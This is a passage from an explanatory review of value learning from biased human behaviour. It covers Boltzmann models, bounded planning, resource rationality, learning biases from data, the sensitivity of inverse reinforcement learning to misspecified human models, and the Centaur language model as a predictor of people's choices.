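Their second, more surprising finding was that an AI with the correct model of a biased person could learn more from her than from a perfectly rational one. Suppose A is better than B by either 1 or 3, and the AI has to work out which. A perfectly rational person picks A every time either way, so the AI learns nothing about the size of the gap. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a person picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the AI can tell the difference after enough choices. Alice's lunch is informative for the same reason. Someone who didn't discount and walked straight to the cafe would show only that she valued the cafe more than a donut.

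Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her preferences. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they swerved off the road to overtake. The AI considered four possible reward functions. Watching the three-step driver typically raised its probability for the right one from 25% to about 50%, while watching the seven-step driver hardly changed it.

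In the random worlds, every bias except loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at some parameter setting. But this comparison used the best setting for each bias, and a real person's biases need not be at that setting. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

The AI also doesn't always need an exact model. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. Even an AI that mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, did better than one that assumed noise. However, each simulated person had only one bias, and the AI knew roughly what to look for. A real person has several biases, and psychologists may not have described them all. Some researchers therefore try to learn a person's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance.

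### Planning that stops early

Some plans fail because the person ran out of time or patience for thinking, even though she wanted the right thing and weighed it properly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this with a maze game in which the player tries to reach one of three coloured gems. Locked doors block the way, and each key opens one door and then disappears. In one game, the player wants the blue gem and uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to it. She should have collected two other keys first, and now she can't reach the gem.

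Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute the player's mistake to her planning. A perfect planner who wanted the blue gem would never have opened that door, and a random slip doesn't explain the move well because the player went to the door on purpose. Their simulated player has a random limit on how many positions she can examine. She usually explores the most promising positions first, judging them by the distance already covered plus a rough estimate of the distance left. When she reaches the limit, she heads for a promising position she has found and plans again from there. If her search ends before she discovers the missing keys, she will open the wrong door even though she intends to get the blue gem.

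The AI weighs hypotheses that each pair a goal with a partial plan. It saves a lot of computation by extending a plan only when the player has reached the end of it. In the gem game, the method averaged less than a second per move. A conventional version of IRL, which first had to work out how to play the whole game for every goal, averaged 154 seconds and did no better than chance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten games, six of which involved detours or failures. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.51 for a Boltzmann model that had advance information about which positions the players would visit. In one game, the player set off with one key and then turned back for another. The human judges soon revised their guesses about which gem she wanted, but the Boltzmann model's guesses changed more slowly because it treats backtracking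 as a fairly likely mistake.

The researchers also tested the method on 150 games by five real players. Three quarters of the way through a game, its best guess of the player's goal was right 79% of the time in the gem game, compared with 33% by chance. In a game about spelling words with blocks, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is a stronger test than agreement with observers, because the researchers knew what each player was trying to do. But the AI only had to choose among three gems or five words, and nobody has a complete list of what a person might want from life.

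### Inferring how far ahead someone thinks

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, aim to infer each person's planning budget along with her goals. They point out that the Boltzmann formula accounts for how good an action is but not how hard it is to discover. Suppose someone in a maze goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue one are easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is no further away but the route to it is harder to work out, and she goes to the blue one. A limit on how far she searches explains the change, whereas perfect planning and Boltzmann noise do not, because each star has the same value in both mazes. An AI that recognised this limit could help by giving her a hint about the first turn towards the orange star.

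Their model adds up the probability of an action over every budget the person might have used:

P(a) = Σ P(b) × P(a | R, b)

Here b is the budget, such as the number of steps she looks ahead, and R is her reward function. Running a separate search for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use search methods that improve an answer step by step. A search 20 steps deep then produces the answers for the 19 shallower searches along the way.

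Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on five simulated walkers with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But they had generated the walkers with the same model they then fitted, so this shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

The gains on human data were much smaller. One test used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the players by skill, their model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time, and a Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they grouped the rounds by difficulty, their model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, their model predicted 44.2% of human moves, against 43.8%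 for a model that varied how much players relied on calculation instead of their first instinct.

Stronger chess players had larger inferred budgets, as did people who faced stronger opponents or had more time per move. In the colour game, the weakest speakers seemed to describe colours literally, while better ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret a word. These patterns suggest that the budgets reflect real differences in how much people reason. However, the chess model assumed that everyone was trying to win, so the chess experiment didn't test whether knowing someone's budget helps an AI work out what they want.

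Later work has extended this approach to other limits. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose limited memory biases their beliefs, a limit it argues earlier models had largely neglected. Someone who returns to a noodle shop that she found closed last week may have forgotten that it was closed. An AI that assumed she had perfect memory would have to explain her return some other way, such as by inferring that she especially likes noodles.

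### Whether biases are sensible economies

If thinking is costly, stopping early can be the right decision. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this into a general method for explaining how people think. They look for the mental strategy h with the best balance between results and effort:

h* = the h that maximises E[value of the result] − E[cost of the thinking]

They don't claim that people solve this equation in their heads. They suppose that people use shortcuts, shaped mostly by evolution, learning and childhood development, that suit the problems people usually face. To study a bias, a researcher works out what a mind with certain limits ought to do and checks whether people do the same.

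In anchoring, people's estimates stay too close to the first number they think of. A person starts from that number and adjusts it bit by bit. If each adjustment takes effort and helps less than the last, she should at some point stop, even though her estimate is still too close to where she began. Lieder and Griffiths argue that many anchoring results fit this account. They also describe research in which people planning a series of moves achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, although they chose the same mental step as the ideal planner only about 55% of the time.

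*Bias by Necessity* (2026), a theoretical preprint, argues that the computation needed to remove certain biases exactly grows factorially, so going from 10 items to 11 would multiply the work by 11. It concludes that biased but efficient thinking is resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited computation. That conclusion is premature, because even if finding a perfect answer takes too much computation, the shortcut people use may not be the best one possible within their limits.

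According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), recent proposals in AI alignment have taken up resource rationality because AI systems will have to serve people with limited cognitive abilities. Resource rationality changes how an AI should interpret a mistake. Suppose a woman signs a phone contract that costs £20 more than the cheapest one, which would have taken her three hours to find. Like Simon's house seller, she settled for something good enough, so her choice doesn't show that she preferred the more expensive contract. Settling was sensible if she values three hours of her time at more than £20. She would still rather have the £20, though, so an AI that can compare every contract in a second should find her the cheaper one.

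The same might be true of Alice. Lieder and Griffiths include hyperbolic discounting among the biases that limited resources can explain, citing the economist Gabaix. In his models, people concentrate on a few things and leave their estimates of everything else close to a default. On this account, Alice may pay little attention to the cafe when she is standing at the door of the donut shop, and so undervalue it. A reminder might then be enough to get her past the shop.

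Smoking is a harder case for Lieder and Griffiths's approach, which they acknowledge depends on people having adapted to the situation, either through evolution over a long period or through enough relevant experience. Cigarettes are too recent for people to have evolved to deal with them, and a smoker may go thirty years before finding out what they have done to her. There is therefore little reason to expect that the way she decides whether to have another will efficiently get her what she values. Many of the decisions people would most like help with, such as choosing a career or a pension, come up rarely and also give slow feedback.

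*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* raises a more basic objection. Resource rationality makes the problem manageable for the individual by leaving the search for good strategies to evolution, but the paper proves that this search is intractable for evolution too. Lieder and Griffiths can reply that they never expected perfection, because they say the processes of adaptation are also limited and people's shortcuts will therefore be only roughly resource-rational. That is a reasonable answer, but an AI still cannot tell in advance whether a given habit is one of the efficient ones.

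It is also unclear what limits people's thinking. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that models in this tradition generally take a cognitive limit as given and derive behaviour from it. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complained that nothing restricts what can count as a limit. A researcher can propose limited time for one bias, limited memory for another and limited attention for a third, and so explain almost anything after the fact. Similarly, an AI that saw Alice eat the donut could always assume that self-control is so hard for her that eating it was her best option, and conclude that she needed no help.

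Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring people's limits separately where possible, and otherwise testing a model on behaviour it wasn't designed to explain. Chess is a good place to try this because the clock records how long players think, whereas there is no comparable measure of the effort of walking past a donut shop. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, published in 2025, used a chess engine to estimate the benefit of further thought in each position. Players took longer when thinking was more useful, and they also took into account that thinking used up their time.

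## Learning a person's errors from data, and the cost of a wrong model

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy, and an AI that allowed for it would conclude that she had misjudged how long the work would take. If the designer had included only hyperbolic discounting, the bias behind Alice's donut, the AI might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

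Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to show what can go wrong when a designer specifies biases by hand. A designer can rarely be sure which bias is at work in a given choice, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn both the planner and the reward function from data.

### Training a planner

The planner is a neural network that takes a task and a reward function and produces a policy. It repeats a calculation much like the Bellman update, but training can change the details, so the network can learn to plan badly in the way a particular person does. If the AI already knows what the person wanted, it adjusts the network until the policy matches what the person did. If it already has the planner, it adjusts only the reward function.

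The AI can't simply learn a person's values and how she plans at the same time. Someone who walks to the noodle shop may like noodles and plan well, or hate noodles and plan as badly as possible, and both accounts fit her behaviour perfectly. This is a case of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. To get round it, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so one network can model her planning in all of them. They also need a second assumption, for which they tried two alternatives.

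In one version, the AI is given the reward function for some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others, much as Reddy and colleagues learned players' expectations from tasks with known goals. In the other, the AI is given none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. The designer first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Because the network starts out planning well, it is unlikely to end up with the explanation in which she hates noodles.

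Known rewards are hard to find outside a laboratory. In a 2020 interview with Shah, the podcast host Daniel Filan mentioned the economists' trick of paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But this holds only for people who weigh probabilities evenly, and the research on lottery buyers suggests that many don't.

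### What the trained planner recovered

Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated people moving around grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. The six kinds of people were a perfect planner, Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, one who was overconfident that their moves would work, and one who was underconfident. Each kind came with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. The researchers gave the AI 8,000 policies and, in one version, the rewards behind 7,000 of them. To score an inferred reward function, they computed the best plan for it and measured how much of the available reward that plan earned.

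| How the AI modelled the person | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned network, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned network, person assumed close to rational | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned network, neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
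| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner from data worked better than assuming one, as long as every method used the same kind of network. But networks plan only approximately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the available reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning biases, and that for the foreseeable future AI systems will need a middle ground between learning from data and using what psychologists already know.

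The full results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. The exact algorithm took no account of bias, yet for all six people who acted without noise, it beat the network that knew some rewards. Its score fell sharply when people made random slips, to only 9% for someone who planned perfectly but acted noisily. Much of the learned network's gain in this test therefore came from handling noise, and Shah and colleagues didn't test an exact planner designed for noisy people. The grids also made the task easier. Shah told Filan that an inferred reward function mostly had to identify the single best square, and a biased person who eventually gets there reveals where it is.

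Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted what people would do in new grids, with the rewards in the same places but the walls moved. For the perfect planner, the network trained with neither assumption predicted best, getting 72% of moves right, but the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. The exact algorithm inferred the best rewards, even though it predicted only 26% of moves correctly, the lowest of any method. Anyone who wanted to learn the planner's rewards would therefore have chosen the wrong method by picking the one that best predicted behaviour.

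Shah had expected known rewards to help far more than they did. They helped a lot for two of the simulated people, but on average they worked only slightly better than assuming the person was close to rational. The study included no real people, and Shah and his coauthors think real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would undermine the assumption that a single planner works for every kind of task. By 2020, Shah wouldn't bet on the method mattering for the alignment of very advanced AI. He had also come to think the Boltzmann formula was a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one.

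### Fitting only how reliable a person is

A simpler option is to keep the Boltzmann formula and learn one number, β, which sets how reliably the person picks the best option. Many researchers leave β at 1 or choose a value by rule of thumb. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues instead gave people a known goal, collected a few pieces of feedback, and chose the β that made the feedback most probable. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and decisions about when to stop a robot. Someone who is clumsy with a joystick may still be good at saying which of two routes is better, so one β may not fit every type of feedback.

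Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person slips and picks an option worth 2 less than the best one. Under her true reward function, the formula gives this choice a probability of at most exp(−2β), which is about 14% if β is 1 but less than 1 in 20,000 if β is 5. An AI that assumes β = 5 will therefore almost rule out her true reward function after one slip, whereas assuming too low a β only keeps the AI uncertain for longer than necessary. Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when in doubt.

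They then simulated people with systematic biases, to see how well a fitted β could account for each bias. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not with optimism. The β that best fitted an optimist in one task often failed to fit her in another, and when the optimism or pessimism was extreme, the formula couldn't reproduce the behaviour well with any of the reward functions they tried. Even where fitting β helped, an AI that knew the true bias often did much better.

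Extreme short-sightedness caused a different problem. The formula fitted that behaviour closely, but it did so about equally well whichever reward function the AI tried, so the close fit didn't help the AI work out which one was right. The fits were probably similar because someone who barely looks ahead acts much the same whatever the later rewards are.

These results make sense because β can represent only errors that look like random scatter, and an optimist errs towards long shots. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the situation, which could describe a driver who is steady on the motorway and erratic when parking. But this still changes only the amount of scatter from one situation to another.

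An AI can also use the fitted value of β to decide what kind of feedback to ask for. Demonstrations teach it most when a person is very reliable, because each one is a choice among a huge number of possible routes. If the person is unreliable, the AI learns more from comparisons, since it usually learns little from a random route but can pick two routes for the person to compare so that either answer is useful. In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β improved what the AI learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people already answered well. It helped especially when the AI could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

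Relying on tasks with a known goal remains a weakness, as it was for Shah and colleagues. A participant can pretend for five minutes that red squares are valuable, but her reliability in that game may not be a good guide to her reliability when choosing a pension.

### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann formula treats each mistake as independent of the last, but people repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by any of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. If the AI knows that her only goal is to get to work quickly, the formula still predicts route B on the fifth day.

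Suppose the formula gives route A a 10% chance each day. The chance that she takes it four days in a row is then 1 in 10,000, yet even after she does, the prediction for day five is still 10%. Alternatively, the AI could assume that people pick a whole policy and stick to it. Say there is a 10% chance that her policy is to take route A on 95% of days, and a 90% chance that it is to take it on only 5%. After one day on route A, the AI would put the chance of her taking it again the next day at 66%, and after four days at 95%.

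Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to policies in this way:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward from following the policy)

Good policies start out more likely than bad ones, and each action the AI sees shifts the probabilities. There are far too many policies to list, so a neural network is trained to generate a varied range of fairly good ones. The model was tested on predicting people's moves in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The standard formula predicted no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of people playing the game, although it had seen less than three minutes of play, all from the current player.

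The model's better predictions helped less than one might expect when it was used to train AI partners for a human player. Partners trained with it worked better with a simulated human than partners trained with the standard formula. But partners that could remember the human's earlier moves did about as well as partners that couldn't, even though the model's main purpose is to make use of those moves. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may just be harder to train.

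The model was also given the players' goal, delivering soup, in advance, so it could classify a repeated detour as an error. Without that information, four days on route A could equally mean that the woman likes the park on the way. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but they left testing this to later work.

### Misjudging what a person knew or planned

A model can describe a person's bias correctly and still lead an AI to the wrong conclusions about her values, because the model is wrong about her situation. Steinhardt and Evans collected examples in a 2017 essay on misspecification. If an AI wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that she was keen to avoid it. Someone who often resets her passwords because she forgets them may appear to enjoy resetting them. A man who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe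 that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about what he values.

Long-term plans are harder still. Someone might do dull work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An AI that thinks she likes dull work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of those days. An AI that understands her goal could be right on all 100, but a small mistake about how the plan works could bring it below 99. Training that rewards only accurate prediction may then favour the first AI, even though it is completely wrong about what she wants.

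The pages a student reads can help show whether she is studying for an exam or simply likes reading. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but they point out that language models that treated text as a simple string of words predicted it better than models that built in grammar. The records available to an AI may also leave out the outcome. A website may log every evening that a student spends on her course notes but never record the exam, or the job she got afterwards.

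They also simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed good planning with random slips. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, since a rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. When she finished it on the ninth day, the model returned to roughly its starting estimate and attributed the whole episode to noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring. An AI using the first model might have removed the task from her calendar on day seven.

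An AI that learns by asking people to make choices still needs a model of how they answer. Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats a person and an AI as partners in a game. Both want the result that the person values, but only the person knows what that is. The AI interprets her choices by assuming that she plays perfectly.

Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered two options at a time. When offered all three, she picks A a sixth of the time, B a third of the time and C half the time. The AI is considering two hypotheses about what she values. A is worth 0 under both, but B is worth 10 and C is worth 5 under the first, while B is worth 5 and C is worth 10 under the second. Showing her all three options carries a small penalty for the AI, so it leaves out A and offers only B and C. She picks B, and the AI becomes confident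 that she values B most. If it had offered all three, C would have been her most likely choice, and seeing her pick C would have led the AI to favour the second hypothesis.

The AI could make this mistake even if it could predict every one of her answers, because it would still assume that she chooses without error. The options it chose to offer have determined what it learns about her values. A better AI would detect that her answers depend on the options offered and remain uncertain about what she values.

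### Whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong answer

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters a lot how quickly errors in the model lead to errors in the values inferred from it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

Hong and colleagues proved a discouraging result for people choosing from a continuous range, such as the settings on a dial from 0 to 1. For any set of observed choices, and any limit on how wrong the AI's model of the person is, some bias within that limit produces a huge error in the inferred reward. Suppose someone prefers low settings and otherwise behaves as the AI assumes, but greatly overrates a narrow band of settings next to 1. The band can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the AI's model.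 But if the AI sees only one choice and it falls in the band, the AI will conclude that she prefers high settings. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, since the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the AI observes.

Their encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × gap between the assumed and the real behaviour

The gap is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, averaged over the situations the person meets. The number c reflects how sharply behaviour responds to changes in the reward. If the formula applies, halving the gap halves the limit on the error. For a short-sighted person, the limit on the gap depends on how wrong the AI is about her discount rate. That limit is much looser for people who look far ahead. For a mistake of 0.01, it is over 400 times as high when the two rates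 are 0.98 and 0.97 as when they are 0.50 and 0.49.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in two reward functions, while Skalse and Abate compare how the two functions rank policies. Their distance is 0 when the rankings are the same and 1 when one function is effectively the reverse of the other.

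Suppose a person prefers A to B by only 0.004. With β = 1, she picks A 50.1% of the time. If the AI's model is off by 0.2 percentage points, the AI may infer that she prefers B by 0.004. Hong and colleagues would count that as a tiny error, but Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible one, because the ranking has flipped. For a single choice between A and B, Hong and colleagues' view seems right, since she barely cares. But a faint preference about one tree would matter a lot if an AI used it to decide whether to plant a forest or cut one down. Skalse and Abate proved that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann formula, a mismatch in behaviour can lead to large errors of this kind, however small the mismatch is.

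They found the same fragility when the AI is wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future. Suppose the AI assumes that a reward keeps 0.90 of its value for each day of delay, when the true figure is 0.91. Suppose also that a reward function gives the person 900 units for visiting the library today and takes away 1,000 tomorrow. At 0.90, these amounts cancel out (900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0), so the AI expects them to have no effect on behaviour and can't tell whether they belong in the person's reward function. At 0.91, the visit is worth −10. If the amounts were a thousand times larger, it would be worth −10,000, enough to outweigh everything else the person cares about. The AI may therefore learn a reward function that fits the person's behaviour perfectly at the assumed rate but is badly wrong at the true one.

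This can happen however close the two rates are, and a similar argument applies if the AI is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to. Real systems are bound to make mistakes of both kinds. For instance, published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal.

An AI that assumes the wrong β, by contrast, will still rank every policy correctly if people follow the Boltzmann formula, as Skalse and Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the crisps example, doubling β halved the inferred difference, but A still came out ahead. Skalse and Abate assume that the AI has seen enough to know the person's policy exactly. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β was harmful, but they gave the AI only five pieces of feedback, and with so little evidence a high β makes the AI too confident in its conclusions.

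### Whether real people meet the conditions

The encouraging result depends on two conditions. One is that the data would be enough to identify the one true reward function if the AI had the right model of the person. Hong and colleagues call this a strong assumption and adopt it to simplify the analysis. Skalse and Abate object that it fails in most real cases. It fails in the library example because reward functions with and without the hidden costs explain the same behaviour.

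The other condition, strong log-concavity, is roughly that as someone comes to value a thing more, an action that has become less attractive to her can't become attractive again. This seems plausible for simple choices, since someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But it can fail when one action serves several purposes. Say that a library and a swimming pool both lie to the north and a cafe worth 6 lies to the south. The library is worth some number between 0 and 10, and the pool is worth 10 minus that number. Someone who mostly values either the pool or the library walks north, while someone who likes them about equally goes south to the cafe. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure.

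Many choices are as ambiguous as that walk north. A person may work late because she loves the job or because she dreads going home. Taken literally, the condition also requires every choice to be evidence about the value in question, but the colour of someone's socks is no evidence of how much she values her health. The proof probably needs this to hold only on average over many choices, and Hong and colleagues expect weaker conditions to be enough. Still, real people almost certainly don't meet the conditions as stated.

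Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, because a method can work in practice even when a theoretical guarantee fails. In small grids and in the Lunar Lander game, with several simulated biases, a smaller gap between modelled and actual behaviour consistently went with a smaller error in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing the lander game. These players tended to crash, as Reddy and colleagues' players had. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then shifted the AI's model step by step from a near-perfect player towards the imitation. As they did so, the AI's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved, with no sudden failures.

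That is encouraging, but the experiment was an easy case. The AI had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Mixing in more of the players' real behaviour also made the model account for all their errors together, whereas a designer usually corrects for one at a time. For example, a smoker might exaggerate the risk of cigarettes and also discount the future steeply. These errors partly cancel, so an AI that ignored both might estimate fairly well how much she values her health. If the designer then corrected only for the discounting, the AI would overestimate how much she values it. The formula limits the error in the AI's estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that each improvement to the model will reduce that error.

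The worst cases are also artificial. No one would take the library with hidden costs seriously as a reward function, and a designer could exclude it by allowing only reward functions built from a short list of things people plausibly care about. Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this kind, but warn that they must not exclude the person's true reward function. That is easy to ensure for a game about landing a spacecraft, but a list for a person's values in general would have to include whatever she does care about, and each added item lets in more reward functions that fit her behaviour just as well.

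## Language models as predictors of human choices

The methods described so far either need a designer to list the biases a person might have or learn those biases from small artificial worlds. A language model learns from much more information, because its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, a lot of which describes people making decisions. Researchers turn it into a model of people by writing out psychology experiments as text and training it to predict what each participant did next.

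### Experiments written out as text

In one typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines by pressing B or C. The transcript starts with the instructions to win as many points as she can. It then records that she pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and pressed B again and won 1 point. For each press, the model takes the transcript up to that point as input and assigns a probability to each key. Training raises the probability of the key she pressed.

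*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known model of this kind. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, trained further on Psych-101, a set of transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning, planning and other topics. The researchers kept Llama's original parameters fixed and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. Training counted errors only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict those rather than the wording of the instructions.

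They scored Centaur by its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which depends on the probability the model gave to each response before seeing it:

NLL = −(sum of ln P(response) over all responses) / (number of responses)

Lower scores are better. A response adds 0.22 to the total if the model assigned it a probability of 80%, 0.69 if 50%, and 2.30 if 10%. Chan and colleagues penalised wrong guesses about reward functions in the same way.

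Overconfidence makes a model's score worse. Suppose a woman picks A over B 73% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 73% scores 0.58 on average, while one that gives it 99% scores a worse 1.25, even though both predict that she will most likely choose A. No model can do better than 0.58 on average unless it finds some pattern in when she picks B.

### What Centaur can predict

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, as well as on experiments that were not in its training data. They compared it with Llama without the extra training and, where they could, with models that psychologists had designed for the particular task.

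| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar kind of task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's score of 0.44 is what a model would get by giving every response a probability of 64%. The equivalent probabilities are 57% for the specialist models and 56% for Llama. Centaur's advantage is moderate but consistent, since it outperformed Llama in every experiment and the specialist models in all but one. Part of its lead in the third test is due to the specialist model's poor predictions, which scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options.

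Researchers can also run Centaur as a participant in an experiment by feeding its own responses back into the transcript. In one slot-machine task, it won about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8). In a study about guessing what other players would do, it predicted people correctly 64% of the time but an artificial player 35% of the time. The human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict.

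Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 consists largely of learning and decision-making tasks and that its participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries. The dataset also leaves out any experiment that can't be written as text.

### Whether Centaur needs to know the task

The instructions in these transcripts often give the participant a goal, such as earning more points. In IRL terms, they supply the reward function, so it matters for value learning whether Centaur uses the instructions.

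Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by altering the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. In one of these tasks, people learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding compared Centaur's scores with those of the specialist models, which had full information about the task.

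| Change to the prompt | What Centaur still had | Tasks on which it beat the specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | A description of each tree, press and result | 4 of 4 |
| Presses only | A bare list of presses, such as J, J, I | 2 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | The descriptions, after an order always to output J | 4 of 4 |

Centaur did significantly worse with each altered prompt than with the original, so it made some use of the missing material. But Liu and Ding conclude that it exploits superficial patterns in the data, such as a person's tendency to repeat or switch their last response, and doesn't truly understand instructions.

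The bare lists are the best evidence for this, because they contain only earlier presses. Removing just the instructions is weaker evidence, because the transcript still records how many points each press earned, and a reader could work out the goal from that.

The result with the misleading instruction is harder to interpret. Liu and Ding scored Centaur on how well it predicted real participants, who had never received the order to output J. Once the transcript shows someone pressing I, a good predictor should infer that this person isn't following the order. The score measured agreement with what people had pressed, right or wrong, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur "continued to choose the correct answers" in this test.

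Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, too found that Centaur could beat specialist models without being told the task. But when they ran the opposite test, removing the record of a person's earlier choices, it did worse than the specialist models on some tasks. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from patterns in a person's previous choices. These patterns are useful for prediction because people tend to repeat themselves. Laidlaw and Dragan's model used them to predict that a commuter who had taken route A four days in a row would take it again. But this method can work without modelling what the person is trying to achieve.

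After the critique, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), who include several of Centaur's developers, reported in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built from on tasks that were new to it. The average effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.28. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The result makes it unlikely that Centaur had just memorised its training tasks, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut, because people's tendency to repeat or alternate choices carries over from one task to the next. Testing Centaur on new tasks without any choice history would be more informative.

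### Why assistants predict people less well

Developers make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text. Then, in post-training, they teach it to follow requests, reason step by step or handle images. In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions using a new dataset, Psych-201. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people, about 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101.

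The researchers tested three families of open models (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3). In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than a version with further training. The average gap in Cohen's d was 0.14 for models trained to reason, 0.11 for those trained to follow instructions and 0.07 for those trained on images.

The gap has also grown over time. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period, so post-training removed more of what they had learned. The effects are still small, and the trend comes from a single model family.

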